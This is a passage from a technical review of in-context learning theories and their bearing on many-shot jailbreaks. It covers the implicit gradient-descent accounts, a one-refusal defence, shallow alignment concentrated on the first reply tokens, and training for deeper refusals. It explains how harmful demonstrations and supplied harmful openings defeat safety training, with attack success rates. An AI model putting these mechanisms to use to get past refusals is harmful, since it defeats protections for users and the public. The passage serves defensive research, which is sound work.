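In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to language models trained on ordinary text. Attention works with three vectors per token. The model compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, and uses the resulting scores to combine the earlier tokens' values. If we leave out the softmax, the demonstrations' contribution separates from the rest:

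attention output ≈ (W₀ + ΔW)q, where ΔW = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of demonstration token i, and W₀ stands for attention to the rest of the prompt. Each product vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix, and a gradient step on a layer of weights also adds up such matrices, each an error multiplied by an input. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the values as errors and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

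The weak point is treating a language model's value vectors as errors. In the regression example, the attention layer did sum the learner's errors, but a language model's vectors needn't be errors on anything. The formula would also look the same if the prompt contained no demonstrations, so the case for implicit fine-tuning depends on experiments.

Dai and colleagues tested GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six text-classification tasks, with up to 32 demonstrations. They also fine-tuned each model on the same examples in the same order, one step per example, changing only the matrices that produce attention keys and values. Demonstrations also corrected 86 per cent of the answers that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89 per cent in the larger one. The two methods changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. Their average cosine similarity,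 which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes.

The overlap in answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because demonstrations worked much better than fine-tuning. On the SST2 sentiment test, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5 to 73.9 per cent, while demonstrations raised it to 92.7 per cent. A method that answers nearly every question correctly will get most of the same questions right as any other method does. The large difference in accuracy is also a reason to doubt that the two methods do the same thing.

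### An exact identity

Dai and colleagues had to drop the softmax. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) found an identity that needs no such approximation. It concerns the part of each layer that processes tokens separately, after attention. This part begins by multiplying the attention output by a weight matrix, W. Call that output a when the context is missing and a_C when it is present. Then

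W·a_C = (W + ΔW)·a, where ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The layer therefore gives the same result with the context as it would without the context if W were changed by ΔW. This change has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row of numbers. Of the many matrices that would satisfy the equation, it has the smallest sum of squared entries.

The identity can be checked with single numbers in place of vectors. Suppose W is 4, and the attention output is 2 without the context and 5 with it. The real model computes 4 × 5 = 20. The formula gives ΔW = 4 × 3 × 2 / 2² = 6, so the alternative model has a weight of 10 and computes 10 × 2 = 20.

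Dherin and colleagues extended the identity to stacks of layers with skip connections, as in real transformers. In this version, the context also changes a vector added at each layer. When they tested it on a ten-layer transformer, the intermediate outputs of the real and alternative passes differed by about a millionth, which is within rounding error.

### What the identity shows

An exact result for real transformers may seem to settle the matter in favour of temporary training. It doesn't, for two reasons.

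The identity holds for any context, even one without examples, and for any weights, even the random weights of an untrained model. It also holds for recurrent networks, which usually learn poorly from context. When Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent layer of similar size, the implied weight changes didn't settle down as the context grew, whereas with attention they shrank towards zero. Transformers' ability to learn from examples must therefore come from the particular changes that attention produces.

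The other reason is that the change depends on the query, the token the layer is processing. Suppose another token in the same prompt has an attention output of 3 without the context and 4 with it. The real model computes 4 × 4 = 16, so the alternative model needs a weight of 16/3, about 5.3, instead of 10. The same demonstrations therefore imply a different weight for every token, including each token of the reply, whereas fine-tuning produces one new weight and uses it for everything that follows.

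Dherin and colleagues also rewrote the weight changes, token by token, as gradient descent on a loss that differs at each step. They acknowledge that the gradient form follows from algebra. For any sequence of additions to a weight, one can construct a loss at each step whose gradient gives that addition. This loss need not measure error on the demonstrations. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the loss becomes the regression loss of von Oswald and colleagues, but this again shows only what a transformer could do.

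Their stronger evidence comes from comparing the implied changes with real ones. In a transformer trained on regression, they fine-tuned the corresponding weights on the same examples. Error on new inputs fell in a similar way with both, and the two changes pointed in similar directions. They also combined the implied changes for up to 100 queries into one fixed change, which approximated the effect of the context on new queries. That is much closer to what people mean by training, but the model had only one layer and was tested only on regression.

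In a many-shot prompt, harmful demonstrations act as a change to the weights, and so does a warning not to comply.

### Untrained models as a check

If in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, a trained language model should resemble its fine-tuned version more than an untrained model resembles its own, because an untrained model can't learn from context. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the smaller model that Dai and colleagues had used.

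Deutch and colleagues first corrected the similarity score. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to the same length before measuring how it changed. If two unrelated random changes are added separately to a vector, this scaling shrinks the original vector both times, so both changes seem to point away from it and so look similar. Deutch and colleagues showed that pure noise can score 0.25 this way, more than the averages Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Deutch and colleagues also changed the score for attention weights to compare the changes in the weights instead of the weights themselves.

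These are the corrected scores for similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning on five of the tasks:

| Task | Attention outputs, trained | Attention outputs, untrained | Attention weights, trained | Attention weights, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
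| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

On attention outputs, the untrained model scored as well as the trained one or slightly better on every task except CB, which is a very small dataset. The similarity that Dai and colleagues found in those outputs therefore can't be evidence of a learned ability. The attention weights support the gradient-descent account better, since the trained model scored clearly higher on SST5 and Subj. Deutch and colleagues' description of the untrained scores as at least as good is fair for the outputs but overstates the results for the weights.

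Deutch and colleagues also pointed out a mismatch in how information flows. In a single pass, a layer can respond only to the layers before it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to a layer depends on the error at the end of the model, and so on the layers after it, which attention can't reproduce. They tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. The average score rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights. These scores are still low, and the new method also made much larger updates, which may account for some of the gain. At best, a modified form of gradient descent fits these models slightly better than the standard one.

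### Order, step size and outputs

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes the claim that some set of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent from the claim that pretraining on ordinary text produces such weights. Most of the theory supports only the first claim.

They give several reasons to doubt that pretraining produces such weights. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in two of the matrices would have to be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. The construction also multiplies by η/N, so one of its fixed weights depends on the number of examples. In the earlier example that multiplier was 0.1. If we repeat the two examples so that there are four, gradient descent still predicts 3, because the average error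 hasn't changed. A layer with its multiplier fixed at 0.1 would predict 6, and with six examples it would predict 9. A prompt can contain any number of demonstrations, so a real model would need some way to adjust the multiplier.

A well-known objection to the gradient-descent account is that the order of demonstrations often changes a language model's answer, whereas gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages over them, so their order makes no difference. Deutch and colleagues reply that the objection doesn't apply if the model takes a gradient step on one example at a time, as in the fine-tuning by Dai and colleagues. This only partly answers the objection. When Shen and colleagues presented eight demonstrations to LLaMA-7B in ten different orders, its predictions varied much more than those of copies trained on the examples one by one.

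Shen and colleagues then compared the model's ten most probable next tokens when given demonstrations with its ten most probable after fine-tuning on the same examples. These two lists overlapped less than lists produced by giving the model the same demonstrations in different orders. On the news-classification task AGNews, fine-tuning reached 42 per cent accuracy with eight examples and 69 per cent with 512. They report that demonstrations reached comparable accuracy with far fewer examples.

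Some of this difference may arise because Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on the examples 200 times, which encourages a model to memorise them, whereas Dai and colleagues went through them once. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons also varied, from one to five rounds of training. It adds that the test data may have appeared in the models' pretraining, and uses artificial languages to avoid this. It isn't obvious how much training should be compared with a prompt, so a failure to match one version of fine-tuning doesn't rule out all of them. Shen and colleagues also couldn't test every part of the model that might act as a hidden learner. They fine-tuned the value matrix of one middle layer and one deep layer, and neither matched in-context learning.

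### Faster than gradient descent

Another objection comes from regression, where the account is strongest. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. They read a prediction off each layer to see how fast the model approached the best answer.

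It was much faster than gradient descent, and closely matched a version of Newton's method. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss. Newton's method also uses the curvature, which indicates how quickly the slope will change and therefore how far to go. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the same first prediction, the two methods approach the correct answer of 6 at different speeds:

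| Step | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |
| 5 | 5.81 | 6.00 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. Newton's method squares the remaining fraction, so it falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, and then 1/256. Each middle layer of the transformer matched about three Newton steps. Gradient descent would have needed hundreds of steps to match some single layers.

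The gap was larger when the inputs varied a hundred times more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still matched 21 Newton steps. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton steps, so an ordinary model could use the method.

They don't claim that the transformer uses Newton's method, since other methods that use curvature matched the transformer's behavior too. They also note later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as gradient descent. The objection rules out the specific picture of one small gradient step per layer, at least for deep softmax models trained on regression, but it is consistent with the broader idea that a transformer can fit a function to its examples within one pass.

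### Harmful demonstrations as harmful fine-tuning

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the account to safety. They argue that harmful demonstrations have the same effect as fine-tuning on them, and that an example of refusal can act as a training step in the opposite direction.

Their first evidence comes from measuring activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful request and recorded the activation at the last token. They plotted it on two axes chosen to capture the differences among harmful and harmless requests given without demonstrations. With one demonstration, the activation lay among those of harmful requests. It moved steadily away as the number of demonstrations increased, and with 16 it lay among those of harmless requests.

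This fits the gradient-descent account, but it would fit almost any account, because something in a model's activations has to change if the model becomes more willing to answer a request as demonstrations accumulate. Chen and colleagues describe the path as nearly linear and infer that each demonstration adds a small, consistent shift. But the path could be straight even if the shifts differed in size. The points are at doublings of the number of demonstrations, so even evenly spaced points would mean that each extra demonstration did less than the one before. Chen and colleagues rely on a derivation to connect the shift to fine-tuning. A more direct test would fine-tune the model on the same demonstrations and check whether the activation moved in the same direction.

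### Testing the derivation

The derivation begins with the rank-one identity of Dherin and colleagues, which holds for any context. It then turns to the activation Z of the request x in a model with weights θ, and gives the activation after N demonstrations as

Z*(x; θ) := Z(x; θ − (η/N) Σ gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on demonstration i. The symbol := means "is defined as". So the formula defines the shifted activation as the one the model would have after a gradient step on the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues then approximate this expression for small steps, and conclude that the demonstrations move the activation in the direction of a gradient step. That conclusion was already in the definition. The identity doesn't fill the gap, because the loss it implies is an algebraic device, whereas gᵢ comes from the loss that real fine-tuning would use to make harmful replies more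 likely.

The formula also doesn't explain why more demonstrations have more effect, which was the observation that prompted it. The factor 1/N turns the sum of gradients into an average. If every demonstration has a gradient of 1 and η is 0.2, the weight changes by 0.2 whether there are 1, 16 or 256 demonstrations.

One way to repair this is to use a sum instead of an average, as Chen and colleagues do in their own formula for explicit fine-tuning. The change then grows from 0.2 at one demonstration to 3.2 at 16 and 51.2 at 256, but the approximation is valid only for small changes. Alternatively, η could grow with the number of demonstrations. Anthropic's second toy model suggests how, since demonstrations take a growing share of attention from the token at the start of the text. With the invented value of 10 used earlier for that token's pull, their share rises from 9 per cent at one demonstration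 to 62 per cent at 16 and 96 per cent at 256. The change would then grow and level off, but this would result from how attention divides its weights and would happen whether or not the demonstrations acted as gradients.

### Where the refusal goes

Chen and colleagues' defence is to add one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal to every prompt. They tested it on prompts with 32 harmful demonstrations, using two public sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and an automated judge. These are the harmful-response rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

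| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal example | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the demonstrations | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among the demonstrations | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

(The starting rate for HarmBench is uncertain, because the paper also gives 63.5 per cent as the model's peak, at 64 demonstrations. The comparison between positions doesn't depend on it.)

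This is an impressive defence. It added about 0.05 seconds to a reply and hardly affected the model's scores on tests of mathematics, science and long documents. But it is much weaker as evidence for implicit training. The refusal lowered the HarmBench rate by 5.5 percentage points when placed at the start and by 59.3 when placed at the end, whereas Chen and colleagues' formula predicts that it works equally well in every position. The formula writes the total shift in the request's activation as the harmful shift plus the safe one, and a sum is the same in any order.

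The formula also can't account for the arrangement that works best, in which the refusal comes after the request. A token's activation can depend only on the text up to that token, so the refusal can't cause the shift in the request's activations that the formula describes. It must act on later activations, at the point where the model begins its reply.

A simpler explanation is that models often give more weight to the end of a prompt. This would also help explain why refusals placed before the harmful demonstrations did so little for Claude 2.0 in Anthropic's test. The gradient-descent account could include this recency effect if the model learned as though it were taking one large training step per example, because the latest example can then overwrite the earlier ones. But Fu and colleagues found that transformers trained on regression favoured recent examples less than that kind of training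 does.

Two other findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal cancels harmful training. With the refusal at the end, Llama's rate stayed at about 4 per cent or less from 32 to 256 harmful demonstrations, although a single opposing step should matter less as the number of harmful steps grows. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal produces an unusually large gradient, but they don't report measuring one. The defence also worked best on attacks that don't rely on a list of demonstrations. Against Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, it cut Llama's harmful-response rate on HarmBench from 77 per cent to zero.

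Recency can't be the whole explanation either. A model that copied the latest reply would refuse everything, but with the defence, Llama wrongly refused 9.2 per cent of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 9.0 per cent without it. The recent refusal seems to matter mainly when the request is harmful.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because the refusal in the last position was both the most recent example and the only one after the request. Placing it between the last harmful demonstration and the request would separate the two. If the rate stayed near 4 per cent, being the most recent example would be enough for the defence to work. If it rose towards the 42.5 per cent found for the middle position, the defence would depend on the refusal coming between the request and the reply.

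## The early-token account: safety training that acts on the first words

A single refusal example protected Llama 3.1 8B far better when placed right before the reply than anywhere earlier in the prompt. The start of the reply is also central to the early-token account, because if a model has mainly learned to open with a refusal, anything that changes the opening removes most of the protection.

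### What shallow alignment means

Qi and colleagues call alignment shallow if it changes the base model's predictions mainly at the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal. In their extreme example, training lowers the probability of a harmful reply's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The whole reply then has a probability of zero, but if something else supplies the first token, the model is certain to produce the rest.

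*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formally defines shallow alignment by two conditions. Up to some position in the reply, the aligned model's predictions closely match the safety training data. Beyond some later position, they are almost the same as the base model's. Neither definition fixes how many tokens count as "a few", so shallowness is a matter of degree.

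Researchers measure it by giving both models the same request and the same partial reply, then calculating the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

KL at position k = Σ P_aligned(v) × log[P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities are conditional on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the reply. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start, one refusing and one complying. If the base model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and the aligned model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the KL divergence is 1.14. Suppose two tokens are also possible ten tokens later. If the base model gives them 0.7 and 0.3 and the aligned model gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the KL divergence is only 0.006.

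### Layers and style are separate questions

"Shallow" here refers to positions in the reply, not to layers of the network. The number of layers that training changes doesn't determine how many predictions it affects, so training could change every layer and still affect only the first few predictions. Young (2026) separates "output depth" from "representation depth" in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* and points out that connecting them would take a theory of how a model's internal states produce its outputs.

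Shallow alignment is different from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is about format and style. A model could adopt a new style throughout a long answer, and that change would be superficial but not shallow. A refusal in the first three words is shallow, but it changes more than style because the user no longer gets an answer.

Evidence about style therefore bears only indirectly on the early-token account. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) isolated the part of alignment that simple token restyling can reproduce. This part was large, especially for safety, but tasks that required reasoning or understanding context also relied on deeper changes.

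In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified 50 tokens, such as "I", "cannot" and "provide", that safety training had made more likely in replies to harmful requests. Boosting these tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut its harmful-response rate from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent, while boosting random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5 per cent, so the model could often avoid a harmful reply without them. The result shows that a small set of tokens matters, but because they intervened at every step of the reply, it doesn't isolate the effect of the opening words.

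### Where aligned and base models differ

Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed these pairs to the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, then calculated the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at each token of the answer. In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

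Qi and colleagues published this result as a plot. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report that the KL divergence for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests from the same collection started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5.

At 1.8 per token, the first five tokens contribute 9 to the total KL divergence, whereas a hundred later tokens at 0.5 each would contribute 50. Most of the total difference could therefore lie outside the opening. But KL divergence counts every difference in prediction, including punctuation and phrasing, so a large difference in later tokens doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to stop giving a harmful answer.

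Aligned models begin their refusals in predictable ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of its replies to harmful requests, and an aligned version of Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7 per cent. To test the importance of the opening more directly, Qi and colleagues made the base models start with such phrases and then continue freely. The table shows how often the resulting replies were harmful.

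| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When their responses were made to begin with a few words of refusal, base models without safety training became almost as safe as their aligned counterparts. Pretraining had already taught them how a refusal continues, so safety training could succeed just by making those opening words likely. This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that developers' training relied on it alone.

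The reverse test gave aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat the opening tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. Its harmful-response rate was 42.1 per cent after five tokens, 51.5 per cent after ten and 57.0 per cent after forty. Most of the rise came within the first five tokens, as the account predicts. Even after forty, though, more than two-fifths of the replies were not judged harmful, so some resistance remained beyond the opening.

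Fine-tuning experiments also support this account. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six gradient steps, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. The researchers then added a penalty that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the aligned model's and constrained later tokens only weakly. The final harmful-response rate was 4.6 per cent for Llama and 1.9 per cent for Gemma with the penalty, compared with 88.9 and 81.6 per cent without it. Protecting the first few tokens was therefore enough to preserve most refusals, even though the harmful examples could still affect the rest of the reply.

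### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest why both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning act mainly on the first words of a reply. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the replies, and nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from replies it generates itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

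Young derives a more exact version for reinforcement learning that minimises expected harm, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Let hₜ be the harm expected from the whole reply once its first t tokens are known. The gradient of expected harm is then:

∇ E[harm] = Σₜ E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁))]

The second quantity in the covariance is the score function, the direction of weight change that makes token yₜ more likely. The outer average is over partial replies the model itself produces. If making a token more likely tends to raise expected harm, the covariance is positive and training makes that token less likely.

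Suppose the first token begins either a compliant response, with probability 0.7 and a harm of 1, or a refusal, with probability 0.3 and a harm of 0. Suppose also that training can adjust only the logit for complying, which the model converts into a probability. The score is 0.3 for complying and −0.7 for refusing. The covariance between harm and score is 0.7 × 1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0 × (−0.7) = 0.21, so training lowers the logit for complying.

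Suppose the model has already complied, and its next token only decides between two wordings of the same harmful answer. Both wordings lead to a harm of 1. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so training gets no signal from this choice. Young defines the *harm horizon* as the point after which the remaining tokens can't affect harm, and proves that every position beyond it contributes exactly zero to the gradient.

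The formula also accounts for the lack of practice that Qi and colleagues described. It weights any signal from tokens after a compliant opening by how often such openings occur. Once training has made these openings a hundred times rarer, the same mistake later in the reply contributes a hundredth as much.

The exact-zero result assumes that earlier tokens completely settle whether the reply is harmful. The measurements on Llama-2 contradict this, since some replies that continued from forty harmful tokens ended up harmless. Young also proves a weaker result that fits these measurements better. The size of the gradient at a position is limited by the square root of its *harm information*, which is how much the token there reduces uncertainty about the final harm. Late positions can therefore still get a weak signal.

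A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training the opening also changes later predictions. Young proves that beyond the harm horizon these side effects are uncorrelated with harm. This could explain why a KL divergence of 0.5 late in a reply still gave little protection. Young suggests checking this by measuring both the KL divergence and how likely the model is to return to a refusal at each position.

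Lyu and colleagues offer a different reason, which is that the base model already expects the later tokens and so learns little from them. They measured the probability that base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful replies. In both kinds of reply, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off.

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss gradient on the correct token's logit has a magnitude of one minus the token's current probability. That magnitude is 0.95 for an unexpected refusal token with a probability of 0.05, but only 0.01 for a later token with a probability of 0.99. Lyu and colleagues proved that if the base model already gives the later tokens probabilities near 1, the model learns mainly from the early tokens under both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The proof assumes a limited number of sufficiently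 small training steps, so it doesn't cover arbitrarily long training.

Real models are much less certain than the theorem requires. Lyu and colleagues treat probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, and present their measurements as support for only a soft version of the assumption. A push of 0.5 on each of several hundred later tokens would not be negligible by itself, but the pushes can cancel. If the base model gives each of two wordings a probability of one half, and the training refusals use each of them half the time, the average push is zero. The base model therefore only needs to predict the continuation of a refusal with roughly the same probabilities as the training refusals, which is a weaker requirement than near-certainty.

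Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens over the course of the reply. They argue that early tokens influence everything after them, while later tokens depend on longer chains of computation and mainly affect their own predictions. This explanation is less convincing than the other two because early and late tokens don't have separate weights that could receive stronger or weaker training.

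Bach and colleagues' main indicator also has a problem. They count "base-favored" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, and treat them as signs of unfinished training. On harmful requests they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 later. But probabilities add up to one, so making one token more likely must make others less likely. Even a perfectly trained model would have base-favored tokens wherever it differed from its base model. Most of those they found were punctuation, formatting and common words.

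### From the opening to demonstrations

None of this work was about demonstrations. To apply it to them, we need three claims:

1. Safety training lowers the probability of a harmful reply mainly at its opening.
2. Demonstrations of compliance make a compliant opening more likely.
3. A reply that has begun by complying usually continues that way.

Together these would explain how a short prompt can overcome extensive training. We can split the log-probability of a reply into a part for the opening and a part for the rest. Suppose safety training subtracts ten nats (units of natural logarithm) from the opening and nothing from the rest. With invented values for the base model, the sums are:

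| | Opening | Rest of the reply | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1 | −200 | −201 |
| Aligned model | −11 | −200 | −211 |
| Aligned model with demonstrations that add ten nats | −1 | −200 | −201 |

The compliant opening has a probability of 37 per cent in the base model and 0.0017 per cent in the aligned model. This reduction, by a factor of about 22,000 (ten nats), would look like excellent safety in any ordinary test. But the demonstrations have to overcome only those ten nats, however long the reply is. If training had also lowered the log-probability of each of 100 later tokens by two nats, the demonstrations would have to overcome 210 nats.

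Some direct evidence supports the claim that demonstrations make compliant openings more likely. In tests by Arora and colleagues, the probability of the harmful replies' three-word opening rose as more demonstrations were added. Shallow alignment explains why safety training does little to prevent this rise, but not what causes it.

The early-token account can be combined with any of several explanations of how demonstrations make a compliant opening more likely. On the Bayesian account, if each demonstration doubles the odds of such an opening, about 15 demonstrations add the ten nats needed. The gradient-descent account can also explain the shift, and it fits well with the finding that actual fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the first few tokens most. A simple tendency to copy how earlier replies began could also produce it.

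The claim that a reply continues as it began is only roughly true. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, even a forty-token harmful beginning led to a harmful reply only 57 per cent of the time. If demonstrations pushed that model's harmful-response rate well above this, it would suggest that they affect the rest of the reply as well as its opening. This is plausible because they stay in the prompt while the model writes the whole reply. The comparison would be imperfect, though, because the beginnings in this test came from another model, and Llama might continue its own more readily.

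### When the whole answer is one word

The personality questions are the strongest counterexample to this account. Enough demonstrations brought back undesirable answers, even though each answer is only one word, Yes or No. A one-word answer has no later tokens for training to have missed, so position within the reply can't fully explain the effect.

A defender of the early-token account could reply that the opening and the answer are the same here, so demonstrations still have only a small penalty to overcome. That reply is consistent, but it relies on the size of the penalty and the strength of the demonstrations. It no longer uses the difference between early and late tokens, which is what made the account distinctive. Demonstrations also help base models with harmless tasks, and shallow safety training can't explain that effect because those models have had no safety training.

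Shallow alignment could still matter for long harmful answers. It would explain why demonstrations don't have to overcome a separate penalty at each of several hundred tokens, but not why they have any effect.

### Training beyond the opening

If safety training is shallow because models never practise recovering from a bad start, developers can give them that practice. Qi and colleagues made 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model learned to refuse immediately, and in the other half it learned to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained the model on ordinary requests paired with its own original answers, which helped preserve its other behaviour.

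The resulting text is unnatural, which may be why it works. The base model doesn't expect a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, so the refusal has a lot to teach it. After this fine-tuning, the KL divergence between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base model was much higher at later tokens of harmful answers. Harmful-response rates fell in every test listed here:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
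| Reply begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the request, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Apart from one of the sampling tests, the improvement was largest on the prompts that most resembled the training. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Its safety training also held up better against later fine-tuning on harmless data, but harmful fine-tuning could still undo it.

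Young's theory gives a reason to expect such training to work. Young adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the model fails to begin a refusal after a harmful partial reply. In the ideal result, the log-odds of refusing at each position beyond the harm horizon rise by the strength of the penalty there. If the base model would begin refusing with probability 0.01 and the penalty has strength 5, the probability rises to 0.60. If the penalty shrinks by 5 per cent with each token, its strength at the fiftieth token is only 0.4, and the probability there rises only to 0.015. Protecting the later parts of a reply therefore requires a penalty that stays strong there, which moves the model further from its base version and may make it less capable.

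Bach and colleagues instead trained models to give less probability to the 100 tokens that the base model favoured most at each point in a harmful answer. Although those tokens are a weak indicator, the training lowered the rate of harmful responses when replies began harmfully. The rate fell from 90.1 to 14.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1 to 16.4 per cent in Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9 to 44.3 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

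Changing the order of training can also affect the reply well past its first words. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO to retrain three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters whose refusals had been removed. They trained on the preference pairs in three stages, from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the model's own answer before retraining is closer to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference against which DPO measures further changes.

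Kumar and colleagues measured suppression, which is how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply. From the 20th to the 100th token, the average was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. The staged method also did better when replies began with 20 harmful tokens:

| Model | Harmful replies, standard DPO | Harmful replies, staged method |
|---|---|---|
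| Llama-3-8B | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% | 15.3% |

These results count against Young's broader conclusion that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. The staged method uses the standard DPO loss. DPO also trains on complete rejected replies written by someone else, so harmful tokens late in a reply can affect training even if the model would never have produced them.

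The lower harmful-response rates are better evidence of deeper safety than the suppression figures. Even standard DPO lowered the log-probability by 3.3 per token, which makes each token about 27 times less likely. Over 81 tokens that adds up to about 267 nats, far more than the ten-nat penalty in the earlier example. A penalty that large on all harmful answers would have stopped the standard models from continuing them in almost every case, yet they did so between a third and three-fifths of the time. DPO probably made the particular wordings measured very unlikely while leaving other harmful wordings available.

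In models that reason before answering, safety training may no longer act mainly on the first few tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) applied safety training to this reasoning and reports a high KL divergence from the base model throughout replies to safety prompts, but very little on general prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the request before deciding how to respond. The difference between its aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Training has moved the critical point later in the reply, but demonstrations that influence the assessment might still change the rest of the reply.

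Qi, Bach, Kumar and their colleagues tested their more deeply aligned models against replies that began harmfully, optimised or rewritten requests, altered sampling and further fine-tuning, but not against harmful demonstrations. If shallow alignment is a major reason why demonstrations work, these models should need noticeably more of them before they comply. But if demonstrations make the whole compliant reply more likely, not only its opening, the increase could be small.

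Existing evidence suggests that a model can resist demonstrations without being trained to recover partway through a harmful answer. When Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the curve relating the number of demonstrations to their effect in Llama 3.1 8B, every final reply in their training prompts was proper from its first word, so the model only had to learn to keep its usual opening after a long run of bad examples.

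## What happens inside the model, layer by layer

Harmful demonstrations might stop a model from representing a request as harmful, or the model might still represent the harm and comply anyway. Its replies don't reveal which of these happens, so researchers have to look at its activations.

### Reading and changing activations

The logit lens converts an earlier layer's activation into next-token probabilities by treating it as the last layer's output. This gives the prediction the model would make if processing stopped at that layer, and it needs no extra training.

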